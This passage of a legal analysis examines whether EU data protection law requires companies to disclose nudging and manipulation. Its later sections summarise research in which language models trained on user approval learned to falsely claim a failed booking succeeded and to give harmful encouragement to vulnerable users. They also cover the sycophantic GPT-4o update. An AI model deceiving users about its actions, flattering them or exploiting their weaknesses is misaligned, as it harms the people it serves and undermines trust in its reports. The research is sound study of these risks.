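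The EDPB also wanted TikTok to eliminate the unfair designs. It did not suggest that TikTok could keep the pop-ups if it explained that their layout made children more likely to choose a public account. A court that treated the countdown the same way might order the app's operator to stop using the impulse score rather than to tell customers about it.

Those who favour a disclosure duty can reply that the EDPB's reasoning is broader than the facts of the TikTok case. Fairness applies to all processing of personal data, including the use of a browsing log to time an offer, and it forbids processing that is unexpected or misleading. The guidelines also say that emotional steering can be more effective when a platform bases it on data it has collected. If a social network used its profiles to find lonely teenagers and showed only them the "lone wolf" message, the EDPB would very probably consider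 this unfair. If the network instead used the profiles to sell those teenagers something, the processing would be much the same, and it is hard to see why it would be fair.

A company could answer that people expect privacy settings to be neutral but expect adverts to promote products. This is a good defence of ordinary advertising, including a countdown that every visitor sees. It is weaker for the shopping app, because customers who expect a sales pitch do not necessarily expect the app to have calculated when they are least likely to resist one.

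## Does the GDPR require a company to disclose that it is nudging users?

No article of the GDPR expressly requires companies to disclose nudging. The CJEU's leading judgments on transparency do not decide whether they must, and neither do national authorities' decisions against WhatsApp, LinkedIn, TikTok and Uber. A lesser-known ruling on the question may exist, since national authorities do not publish every decision in full, but for now the answer depends on how courts would apply more general provisions.

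A duty to disclose nudging might arise from five parts of the GDPR: the duty to state purposes, Recital 60, the fairness principle, the duty to explain automated decisions, and the conditions for valid consent. Each would require a company to disclose something slightly different. For example, the duty to state purposes might require a shopping app to tell customers what it is trying to achieve with their data, but not why its countdown clock influences them.

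### The Google location decision

In September 2026 the DPC fined Google €403 million over its use of location data. In a video statement, its deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, came close to addressing whether companies must disclose nudging. He said that because of Google's failures, people may not have known that Google was using their location to "influence them with ads or infer their interests" (Duball, *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry*).

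The inquiry covered the period from May 2018 to February 2020. Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026) describes two of the features involved: Web & App Activity, a setting that tracks browsing and search history, and Location History, which maps where people have been with their phones. The DPC also examined Location Accuracy, a feature of Android. Coker (2026), in *Google Hit with €403m GDPR Fine Over Location Data Practices*, lists the violations:

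- Google processed location data unlawfully and unfairly in Web & App Activity and Location History.
- It could not demonstrate that Location Accuracy complied with the principle of lawfulness, fairness and transparency.
- It breached its transparency duties for all three features.
- It kept location data from Web & App Activity and Location History for too long.

None of these is a finding that Google failed to disclose a technique of influence. Doyle was describing what the violations may have led to. The phrase "influence them with ads" may also mean only ordinary targeted advertising. If so, the complaint is that Google failed to make a purpose clear, because Google Maps users did not realise that their movements affected which adverts they saw.

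The DPC's full reasoning might show whether it meant more than this. Duball reported that the DPC did not immediately publish the decision, and it is unclear whether it has since. In late November, the recent entries on the DPC's website included full decisions on two inquiries into Ireland's health service, but not the Google decision (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

Google says the case concerns old policies that it has since changed. In November The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026) reported that the company was contesting the penalty, which consists of eight fines for eight findings of infringement. According to Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*, the Irish High Court held that appeals under section 142 of the Data Protection Act 2018 can contest the decision to impose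 a fine but not the findings of infringement. If Google has used that procedure, the court may never consider how clearly the company should have explained its use of location data.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's opinion

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data and advises them on new laws. Its views do not bind companies. The *EDPS Opinion on online manipulation and personal data* (2018), published two months before the GDPR began to apply, describes online manipulation as the last stage of a cycle. Companies collect data, build profiles from them and use the profiles to personalise what people see, with effects that range from trivial to seriously harmful. They also record how people react, which gives them more data for the next attempt.

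In one of the EDPS's examples, a platform tells users that its feed shows the most "relevant" content but arranges the feed to maximise its own revenue. The platform gives users the wrong reason for the selection, or at best an incomplete one. The EDPS concluded that advertisers would need to tell people in advance what forms of processing they plan and then keep to the purposes they had stated, but it did not say that they must explain how a message persuades.

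The EDPS also said that data protection authorities can examine whether profiling and targeting are lawful, transparent and fair, but that the fairness and truthfulness of the messages themselves are "not for the data protection law to regulate". On this view, the wording and design of the shopping app's countdown would be left to other regulators, while the GDPR would still apply to the app's decision to target an impulsive customer at 23:30.

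### Is steering people a purpose?

Article 13(1)(c) requires a company to state the purposes for which it intends to use personal data. If an app uses its browsing log to get people to buy more, that looks like a purpose, and "to personalise offers" describes what the system does rather than what it is for. How the company judges success can reveal the real purpose. If its engineers keep a new version of the offer system when sales rise and discard it when they don't, the company would find it hard to claim that the system exists for the customer's convenience.

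Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and Joost Poort made a similar argument about prices in *Online Price Discrimination and EU Data Privacy Law* (2017). They argued that a shop that uses personal data to charge people different prices must tell them, because it has to be open about the purpose of the processing, even though Articles 13 and 14 do not mention personalised prices. Timing an offer to reach someone in a weak moment resembles personalised pricing, since in both cases the shop uses a profile to get more money from a particular customer.

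The best objection is that the impulse score and the countdown are only means of selling goods. The GDPR's wording supports this. Article 4(7) refers to "the purposes and means" of processing, so the legislators distinguished between the two, and Article 13 requires companies to state the purposes, not the means. On this view, the company would not have to describe the score, just as it does not have to name its database software.

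However, the same activity can be both a means and a purpose. The company calculates the score to find impulsive customers, and it finds impulsive customers to sell them things. This matters because, in the WhatsApp decision, the DPC expected WhatsApp to link each processing operation to its own purpose. A company that had to state why it calculates an impulse score would have to write something like "to identify customers who buy on impulse". It could not truthfully answer "to sell goods", because that is also why it does everything else.

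This argument makes a good case for requiring the company to disclose its goal. It also makes a reasonable case for requiring it to disclose that it searches for impulsive customers, though that depends on whether the courts accept the DPC's approach. It gives little support for requiring an explanation of the countdown, because the clock's effect depends on people's fear of missing out, and the company uses the same data for the same purpose whether it shows a clock or a plain banner.

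### Recital 60 and the closed lists

The "further information" that Recital 60 calls for could easily include the fact that a company is covertly nudging users. But a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and the lists of required disclosures in Articles 13 and 14 appear to be exhaustive.

The history of those lists strengthens the objection. The binding articles of the GDPR's predecessor, Directive 95/46, required companies to provide "at least" certain items, plus any further information necessary to guarantee fair processing. In *Planet49* (2019), the CJEU relied on the words "at least" when it held that a lottery website had to tell visitors how long its cookies would last, even though the directive did not list the duration. The GDPR has longer lists, but its general call for further information appears only in a non-binding recital. Companies can reasonably infer that they need to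 provide only the listed items.

Supporters of a duty to disclose nudging can cite *Bara* (2015). The Romanian tax authority had passed self-employed people's income data to a health insurance fund, which then demanded unpaid contributions. The CJEU held that fair processing required the authorities to inform people about the transfer. The GDPR kept the fairness requirement in Article 5(1)(a), and it could still create a duty to inform people in circumstances the drafters did not foresee.

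*Bara* shows that fairness can require disclosure, but not that it can add a completely new item to a list of required disclosures, because the old directive already mentioned the recipients of data as something people might need to know. A court that wanted to require companies to disclose nudging would therefore have to find the duty in the fairness principle and could cite Recital 60 only in support.

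### Does secrecy make the processing unfair?

The requirement in Article 5(1)(a) to process data "fairly" is vaguer in English than in some other languages. The German text requires companies to process data in accordance with "Treu und Glauben", or good faith, and the French text requires processing to be "loyale". All the language versions carry equal weight, and the German and French wording suggests that fairness concerns how a company treats the people who entrust it with their data. A company could therefore break the rule even if its privacy notice were clear.

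In *Data Protection and the Role of Fairness* (2018), Damian Clifford and Jef Ausloos divide the fairness principle into fair procedure, which includes transparency, and a fair balance between the interests of the company and those of the person. In its guidelines on data protection by design, final since 2020, the EDPB likewise says that controllers should not exploit people's needs or vulnerabilities. The EDPB has also enforced fairness separately from transparency. In December 2022 it found that Meta had presented Facebook and Instagram to users in a misleading way, and it instructed the DPC to add a breach of fairness to the transparency breaches the DPC had already identified.

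On this reading, the shopping app treats its customers unfairly when it searches their shopping data for a weakness and uses that weakness against them without their knowledge.

One objection is that much normal marketing would then be unfair. Suppose a supermarket notices that a customer buys chocolate on Fridays and sends a chocolate voucher every Friday. The customer may be trying to lose weight, and the supermarket is using personal data in a way that makes this harder. If this were a breach, supervisory authorities would have to decide which purchases are good for people. They are poorly equipped to do that, and the EDPS's remark about messages suggests that it isn't their job.

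But the supermarket relies on a taste the customer would recognise, whereas the app selects people because they decide badly at a certain hour. The Article 29 Working Party drew a similar line when it listed the use of known vulnerabilities among the factors that can make targeted advertising significant under Article 22. The EDPS's limit doesn't protect the app either, since the EDPS excluded the fairness of messages from data protection law but kept the fairness of profiling and targeting within it.

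People's expectations also count. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised adverts without their consent. The court was considering whether Meta could rely on legitimate interests. If users need not expect personalised adverts, they have even less reason to expect a company to search for their weak moments. The EDPS mentions software that predicts sadness or tiredness from the way someone types. A customer might guess that a shop remembers past purchases, but is unlikely to guess that it can detect tiredness from slow typing.

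Whether the company must disclose the nudging or stop it depends on whether the wrong lies in the secrecy or in the exploitation. Zardiashvili draws a similar distinction under consumer law, where influence with some hidden aspect is treated as deception, while adverts tailored to exploit vulnerabilities can be an aggressive practice. Zardiashvili explains that lawyers have mostly discussed manipulation under data protection law instead because consumer law relies heavily on complaints, and people rarely complain about influence they have not noticed.

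Fairness is probably the strongest basis for acting against the worst cases, such as betting offers timed to reach a gambling addict, but an authority would be least satisfied with a better privacy notice in those cases. Fairness works best as a basis for disclosure in intermediate cases, where the company exploits a mild weakness and customers who knew about it could reasonably decide to put up with it.

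### The consequences that a company expects

If choosing a message counts as an automated decision under Article 22, the company must explain the decision's "significance" and "envisaged consequences". This part of the law comes closest to describing influence, because the consequence a persuader envisages is that people will do what it wants.

The Working Party's guidelines on profiling give the example of a car insurer that sets premiums by monitoring how its customers drive. To explain the consequences, the insurer tells them that dangerous driving may lead to higher payments, and it provides an app that compares fictional drivers, including one who accelerates hard and brakes at the last minute. The shopping app could similarly compare two fictional customers, one who browses at lunchtime and sees an ordinary list of discounts, and another who browses late at night, sees countdowns and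 spends more.

The company could estimate the difference. Suppose it tested the system on customers with high impulse scores, and those who saw the countdown at 23:30 spent an average of €36 a month, while similar customers who saw it at random times spent €30. The company would expect the timing to increase these customers' spending by an average of €6 a month, or €72 a year. It could hardly say that this consequence was too uncertain to mention, since it built the system to produce it.

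A company could object that the duty applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an extra €6 a month is unlikely to qualify. It can also cite the test results to show that the average effect is small. It could argue that any extra spending results from the customer's own decisions rather than the system's, but this argument is much weaker if the company designed the system to increase spending and measured the result.

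However, an average can hide serious harm. If most customers spent nothing extra but a few with a compulsive buying disorder spent hundreds of euros that they didn't have, the choice of message could significantly affect those few. The company would then owe them an explanation, even if the typical customer had lost very little. The argument fails for most nudges because they don't meet this threshold, but for the rare ones that do, no other provision requires as much detail.

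### Can people consent to an influence they don't know about?

A company that relies on consent has to show that the consent was informed. In *Planet49*, the CJEU said that the information given to users must let them easily determine the consequences of agreeing. A customer who agrees to "personalised offers" probably expects discounts on things they like. If agreeing means the app will look for the hour when they are most likely to overspend, they have not been able to judge what they were agreeing to.

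Under this argument, silence has much more serious consequences for the company than under the others. A company that gives incomplete information under Article 13 can often correct the breach by rewriting its notice. But if the consent was invalid, as the CNIL found in Google's case in 2019, all processing that relied on it was unlawful.

Companies can object that informed consent does not require complete knowledge. The EDPB's guidelines on consent list the minimum information a company must give: the controller's identity, the purpose of each operation, the type of data, the right to withdraw and, where relevant, information about automated decisions and risky transfers abroad. The list does not include methods of persuasion. Advertisers don't explain the psychology behind their adverts, so if consent required customers to understand it, nobody could validly consent to personalised advertising.

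That objection is a good reason not to require companies to explain psychology, but a weaker reason to let them withhold the impulse score. The EDPB describes its list as a minimum and accepts that people may need more information to understand some kinds of processing. A sensible test is whether the missing fact would make many people refuse. Few would refuse on learning that a button is orange because orange sells better, but many might if they learned that the app rates their self-control. This test is not in the GDPR, but it follows fairly naturally from the CJEU's emphasis on consequences.

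A score that in effect identified people with a compulsive buying disorder could count as health data, and the company would normally need explicit consent to use it.

A company could try to avoid the problem by relying on legitimate interests instead, but a system that works better when customers don't know about it would be hard to defend when weighed against those customers' interests.

### Objections to any duty of this kind

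Article 12 concerns only the form of information, so a short, clear notice that omits nudging complies with it. This is one of several objections to every version of a duty to disclose nudging, but none of the five arguments for the duty depends on Article 12.

Another objection is that a persuasion technique is not a processing operation. Showing customers a countdown clock to make them fear missing out does not in itself use their data, but deciding which customers see it does. One test is whether a different customer would have seen something else at the same moment. If so, the app has used personal data to make the choice, and the company has to account for that use. The company does not have to do this for an orange button that everyone sees.

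This also explains why nudges that involve no personal data, such as the countdown the shop shows to every visitor, fall outside the GDPR. This boundary can produce odd results. Suppose a shop analyses its customers' records, finds that countdowns increase sales most at 23:30 and then shows one to everybody at that hour. It must disclose that it analyses purchases to improve its marketing, but the GDPR doesn't require it to disclose anything about the countdown, even though it learned how to exploit its customers' tiredness from their own data.

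Companies can also argue that it would be unjust to punish them for breaking an unwritten rule. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the law to define punishable conduct in advance, and in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the CJEU held that authorities can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent breach. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, even if it didn't know it was infringing the GDPR.

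That makes a large fine for failing to disclose a nudging technique unlikely today. It would be easier to fine a company for concealing an impulse score, because the Working Party has told companies since 2018 to disclose the categories of inference they make. An authority that wanted to establish a new duty could also start by ordering a company to change its notice, since such an order does not require proof of fault. If the company appealed, the courts would have to decide whether the duty exists.

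The last objection comes from people who distrust manipulation as much as the supporters of disclosure do, but fear that a duty to disclose would make exploitation respectable. A company could add a sentence about impulse buying to its notice, carry on as before and tell critics that it had warned its customers. Zuiderveen Borgesius, in his work on behavioural targeting, argued that informed consent alone does not protect people well enough and that lawmakers should consider banning some practices. The EDPS likewise called transparency only part of the solution, because people often have no real choice even after they receive a notice.

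The GDPR's requirements are cumulative, so even full disclosure does not make processing lawful if it is unfair or lacks a legal basis. The more serious risk is practical, because an authority with few staff can check a notice much faster than it can investigate a targeting system, and may be tempted to check only the notice.

### The countdown under each argument

The table shows how the five arguments apply to the shopping app, which uses an impulse score to time its countdown, and to the shop that shows every visitor the same countdown.

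| Basis | Countdown timed by an impulse score | Same countdown for every visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes, Article 13(1)(c) | The company must say that it uses browsing data to choose and time offers, and arguably that it looks for impulsive buyers | The shop uses no personal data to show the clock, so it has no purpose to state |
| Recital 60 | Supports telling customers about the profile, but cannot create a duty alone | Does not apply to the clock |
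| Fairness, Article 5(1)(a) | The company arguably has to reveal the hidden use of the score or stop it | The GDPR's fairness principle does not cover the clock, even if the pressure is unfair |
| Envisaged consequences, Article 13(2)(f) | Applies only if the effect is serious, for example on a compulsive buyer in debt | The shop makes no decision about an individual |
| Informed consent, Articles 4(11) and 7 | Consent to "personalised offers" is doubtful if the company conceals the score | The shop does not need GDPR consent to show the clock |

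### Four notices

How much the operator has to disclose becomes clearer with actual sentences. Each of these is more candid than the one before.

| What it reveals | Possible wording | Does the GDPR require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | "We use what you browse and buy, and the times you open the app, to choose your offers and when to show them." | Clearly |
| Goal | "We choose the offers and times that we predict will make you spend more with us." | Arguably, with a strong case |
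| Technique | "We estimate how likely you are to buy on impulse. If the estimate is high, we show you more offers with a countdown." | Arguably, with a weaker case |
| Particular moment | Beside the clock: "You are seeing this now because you tend to buy without much thought late at night." | Probably not |

The sentence about personalisation states a purpose in enough detail for customers to know what the company does with their data. After the WhatsApp decision, a company that wrote only "to personalise offers" would take a considerable risk.

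The case for disclosing the goal is strongest if the company relies on legitimate interests, because it must then state its interest, which is to sell more. If it relies on consent, the duty depends on whether steering counts as a purpose of the processing. The company could cite Article 13(4), which exempts information people already have, on the ground that everybody knows shops want to sell things. But customers may not know that the app ranks offers by how much each customer is likely to spend. If the app labels those offers "picked for you", many will assume that it ranks them by how well they suit the customer, as in the EDPS's example of the "relevant" feed.

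Of the two sentences about technique, the one about the impulse estimate has stronger legal support than the one about the countdown. After *Másdi*, the company should disclose the category of data to which the estimate belongs, though it might choose a vague one. Fairness and informed consent both favour the franker wording, especially if the app knows that some of its customers are in debt or very young. The choice of a countdown clock over a banner is hard to describe as either a purpose or a category of data.

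The notice beside the clock probably goes further than the law requires, mainly because of its timing. Articles 13 and 14 do not require the company to explain again each time it uses the data as it said it would. A customer can ask for the score afterwards under Article 15. If the choice of message were an automated decision, the customer could also ask how the system made it, but the answer might arrive a month after the purchase. The company must still not mislead people at the time, for example by writing "You have been chosen at random" beside the clock.

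Yet only this last notice would reach customers while they were deciding whether to buy, and the influence would be hidden unless they knew about it then. The GDPR's clearest duty therefore produces the sentence that reveals the least about the manipulation, and a company could comply with it without its customers knowing why the clock had appeared.

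## What must be disclosed when an AI system learns to manipulate by itself?

The company behind the shopping app calculates an impulse score, so it knows it is looking for people who buy without much thought. Another company could exploit the same people without deciding to. It might train a system to sell more, and the system might learn to use pressure on customers who respond to it. The company can honestly deny that it set out to manipulate anyone, and it may not know that its system does so.

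### How a sales target can lead to manipulation

Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, note that most AI technologies optimise metrics, which define what the system is trying to achieve. For a shop, the metric might be purchases within a day of a message. The process then works roughly like this:

1. The system tries different messages on customers and records who buys.
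2. It looks for patterns that link customers' past behaviour to their responses.
3. It shows each customer the message with the highest predicted chance of a purchase.
4. It uses the result to improve its next prediction.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers, 100 of whom usually open its app late at night. It has two messages, both truthful.

| Message | Purchases by the 900 other customers | Purchases by the 100 late-night customers | Late-night purchases that customers are still happy with a week later |
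|---|---|---|---|
| "€20 off headphones until Sunday" | 45 | 8 | 7 |
| "Only 2 left at this price. Decide now." | 36 | 20 | 5 |

Sending everyone the first message produces 53 purchases, and sending everyone the second, urgent message produces 56. The system can reach 65 by sending the urgent message only to the late-night customers. It will learn to do so because its metric counts all 20 of their purchases, including the 15 they regret. If the engineers had counted only purchases that customers were still happy with a week later, the system would have sent the late-night customers the first message too.

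To do this, the system needs only a statistical link between late visits and responses to urgency, not a concept of impulsiveness. This makes the GDPR harder to apply than in the shopping app's case, because the company may hold no separate record that labels anyone as impulsive. The app's operator has a score that it can describe in a notice or hand over on request.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), an early account of the problem, separates a system's incentive to manipulate from its intent. An incentive exists if changing a person's behaviour or state of mind is one way for the system to increase its reward. Engineers can look for an incentive by checking whether a diagram of the system contains a path from its actions, through the user, to the reward. The system may still not act on the incentive, for example because it has too little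 data. But a company can spot the incentive before the system has harmed anyone, which matters for what the company can legally be expected to foresee.

The evidence from real recommender systems was suggestive at the time. Platforms had to deliberately demote angry posts and clickbait, which fits the idea that their systems had learned to exploit such content. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the way posts spread between users could also explain part of this.

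### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot can develop similar habits if its developer trains it on user feedback. Users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and training makes replies like the popular ones more likely. Someone who wants to hear that a bad idea is good may reward the chatbot for agreeing.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, by rewarding it for approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in each of four settings. In one, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking.

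In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist. The researchers made only some users easy to win over with harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when that information did not describe them as gullible.

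Two attempts to fix the problem worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the first model from lying about bookings, but the first model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

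Language models played all the users in these experiments, so the 2% figure shows what training can produce and does not measure how often it happens in real products. A milder real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which had probably amplified the problem. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. It did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people, but it found that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the effects worse.

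Commercial goals can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The starting rates were often low. In the sales task, one model's rate of misrepresenting products rose from 0.91% to as much as 1.43%. Real people preferred a trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases. These pitches weren't tailored to individuals, so if a shop showed one of them to every visitor, the GDPR would not require it to disclose the misleading technique.

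### Would the company notice?

OpenAI's pre-launch tests had generally looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could delay a release. Williams and colleagues likewise found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared.

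A general test of manipulation may not solve this. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments, from negotiations to office-style tasks, and ranked them in each environment by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A company can therefore infer almost nothing about how a model will behave in one task from its good result in another.

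Counting manipulative messages is also different from measuring their effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either read information cards or talked to Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health. The model had a hidden goal of changing their view, and in one version the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success. Results also differed by topic and country.

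A company can therefore learn what its system does to people, but it has to test the system on the task it performs, with the kinds of users it serves, and examine the results for small groups separately. If the company checks only averages, it may sincerely believe that it has nothing to disclose.

### How much do personal data add?

The GDPR deals with influence that uses personal data, so it matters how much of a system's persuasive power comes from that data. In a 2025 study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the US debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were about 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a human without them. An increase of that size would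 raise a 50% chance to about 64%.

Because the comparison is with humans, part of this gain may come from GPT-4 itself rather than from the personal data. Without the data, however, GPT-4 did not clearly outperform people.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect in experiments with about 77,000 people, also published in 2025. Personalisation changed political attitudes by less than one percentage point on average. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the number of facts in a model's replies mattered more. They suggest studies disagree partly because researchers define and apply personalisation differently. They cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which adverts matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

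The experiments by Salvi and Hackenburg concerned political arguments. Neither tested a system that has months of someone's conversations or chooses when to make an offer, so a company can't use the small effect as proof that its own targeting is harmless. The company can measure how much personal data contributes by running the same system with and without that data. In the headphone example, the best untargeted message produced 56 purchases and the targeted system produced 65, so using the customers' habits added nine.

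### What counts as a purpose or an envisaged consequence?

Article 13(1)(c) refers to the purposes for which the personal data "are intended". This wording favours a company that did not know what its system had learned, because it can hardly have intended a tactic it was unaware of. But the company did choose the metric its system optimises, so a shop would still have to say that it uses customers' browsing habits to select the messages most likely to make them buy. Similarly, a developer that trains a chatbot on users' approval would have to disclose that it does.

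The position changes once the company discovers the tactic. If the shop's analysts report that urgency works best on late-night customers and the managers keep the system as it is, they have knowingly accepted the tactic. A lawyer for the shop could still call it a means of selling rather than a purpose. That argument would be harder to make if the shop used the finding to build a list of late-night customers for other campaigns. Article 13(3) would then probably require the shop to inform those customers first, because it would be using their data for a new purpose.

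The "envisaged consequences" in Article 13(2)(f) could cover more, although only for automated decisions under Article 22. The language versions differ on whether a consequence must be intended. The German text uses "angestrebte" (aimed for), while the French "prévues" can mean either planned or foreseen. Under the French wording, a company would have to disclose a harmful side effect it has measured, even one it regrets, whereas under the German wording it could argue that it never aimed for that result.

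The broader reading fits *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* better, because a person needs to know about a decision's harm to challenge it, whether or not anyone intended that harm. Under that judgment, the company also could not limit its description to what its engineers had hoped the system would do. The CJEU has not yet applied this reasoning to a tactic that emerged from training.

Neither reading clearly covers effects that a company could have found but never looked for. The fairness principle might cover them, because Article 5(1)(a) does not mention intent. If a company ignored well-known risks of its training method, an authority might also find the company negligent, and negligence is enough for a fine.

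### Does Article 35 oblige the company to look?

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The controller must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and plan measures against them. It must review the assessment when the risk changes.

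Not every recommender system reaches this threshold. In 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party listed nine criteria and advised that meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. The criteria include scoring people, processing data on a large scale, using new technology and dealing with vulnerable people. A companion chatbot with many lonely users would meet several of these, while a small shop's system that recommends socks to shoe buyers might meet none.

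Article 35 requires a company to assess the risks of the system it actually runs. If the system learns from sales or approval, the incentive to manipulate is visible in its design, and the research on user feedback is public. An assessment that left out manipulation, or dismissed the risk without evidence, would be hard to defend. This makes a good case for a duty to test high-risk systems, though no court appears to have confirmed one. Article 35 does not mention manipulation or prescribe experiments, so a company could still argue that a written discussion of the risk is enough.

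In the headphone example, a useful test might be for the shop to ask buyers a week later whether they were happy with their purchase. If all the other customers were happy, 15 of the 65 buyers, or 23%, would report regret. Among the late-night customers, 15 out of 20, or 75%, would. The shop would also have to repeat the test after retraining the system, because the system might have found another tactic.

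Article 35 does not require the company to publish its assessment. If a high risk remains despite the company's safeguards, Article 36 requires it to consult the supervisory authority, but not to send users the results. The assessment matters for disclosure mainly because the company can no longer say it was unaware of the risk. If it has recorded the 75% figure but kept it from customers, it cannot easily claim that their consent was informed.

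### The Replika decision

The Italian supervisory authority, the Garante, has examined Replika, a chatbot that learned from its users' reactions. Users of the app create a virtual friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. The app's American maker, Luka, told the Garante that it collected reactions such as "like", "love" and "meaningless", satisfaction ratings for conversations, and short extracts from users' chats. Luka used this material to improve the language model behind Replika, after removing names and other identifiers.

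The Garante blocked the app in Italy in February 2023 and later allowed it to return on conditions. In the final decision, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), it assessed the privacy notice that had applied on the day of the block and found that:

- it was available only in English
- it did not distinguish between using data to hold conversations and using data to develop the model
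- it did not give a legal basis for each use
- it did not say how long Luka kept the data
- it did not make clear that the service was only for adults
- it could mislead users about transfers of their data to the US and about automated decisions

The notice's failure to distinguish between the two uses is the flaw most relevant to manipulation. Users who pressed "love" could not learn from the notice that they were helping to train the model. Luka's impact assessment did separate the two uses, but the Garante held that such an assessment is not the document for informing people. The version Luka submitted also had no date or signature, so Luka could not use it to prove that it had identified its legal bases in time.

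The finding on automated decisions was that the notice included too much information. It described people's rights under Article 22, which gave the impression that Luka made such decisions, but Luka said that it did not. A company that added a vague warning about manipulation to protect itself could face the same objection if the warning did not match what its system does.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million over Replika for the transparency breaches, the missing legal bases and the lack of age checks. The EDPB's summary, *AI*, does not break down the amount. The Garante also ordered Luka to correct the remaining faults in its notice and age checks within 30 days. It did not find that Replika had manipulated anyone, or that Luka should have disclosed what the model had learned from users' reactions.

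In its press release on the fine, *AI*, Garante privacy announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model, including its assessment of the risks. That inquiry could address learned manipulation more directly. The regulator also noted a pending appeal against the decision. No ruling on the appeal or result of the second inquiry appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Chatbots with memory and adverts

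By late 2026 many general-purpose chatbots could remember users between conversations, and some carried adverts or supplied data for them. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise adverts and other content, at first outside the EU. OpenAI started testing adverts in ChatGPT in the US in early 2026, and said it would label them and they would not influence the chatbot's answers.

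*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that chatbots that remember earlier conversations can make users feel understood and so encourage them to keep talking. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes interfaces that exploit people's urge to build and maintain relationships. Participants also reported limits on conversations, which the study treats as a way for companies to make money from users' engagement.

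Under the GDPR, answering a question, remembering it, training a model on it and using it to choose adverts are different purposes. After the WhatsApp and Replika decisions, a company should state each purpose, its legal basis and the data it uses. The company also has to tell users before it starts using stored conversations for adverts, and it would normally need explicit consent to use conversations about illness or sexuality this way.

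A promise that adverts do not influence answers also has to remain true after training. Suppose a company keeps advertisers away from its chatbot but rewards the model for longer conversations, which leave room for more adverts. The promise would be literally correct, since no advertiser has paid for a particular answer, but it would still be likely to mislead users because the advertising business has affected how the chatbot talks.

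A truthful notice can describe learned behaviour without claiming that anyone planned it. The maker of a companion app might write:

> "We train your companion on users' reactions, so it learns to say things people like to hear. It remembers what you tell it and adapts to you."

The GDPR's rules on purposes support most of this, though the phrase about what people like to hear goes somewhat further than a statement of purpose. If the company had tested the app and found a problem, it could add:

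> "In our tests, people who told it they were lonely found it harder to end a conversation when memory was on."

The legal case for this second passage rests on fairness and informed consent, and on Article 13(2)(f) if the effect is serious enough for Article 22. The passage would be much more useful to a lonely user than a statement that the companion "may influence your emotions". A company that has run no such test cannot write the second passage, and it should not claim that its companion never manipulates people, because it has no basis for that claim.

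## Which other EU laws require disclosure of manipulation or ban it?

The GDPR deals with manipulation only where a company uses personal data to influence someone. Other EU laws address influence more directly. Some make companies reveal whom they target and on what basis, and others ban certain techniques even if the company discloses them. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) lists seven strands of EU law that affect dark patterns, several of them only implicitly. The table covers the strands most relevant to personalised influence, along with one proposal and the rules on prices and political adverts.

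| Law | Whom it binds | What they must disclose | What it bans | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Traders dealing with consumers | Important information that consumers need to make a decision | Misleading and aggressive practices | In force |
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6(1)(ea) | Traders selling online or otherwise at a distance | That an automated system personalised the price | Nothing relevant here | Has applied since May 2022 |
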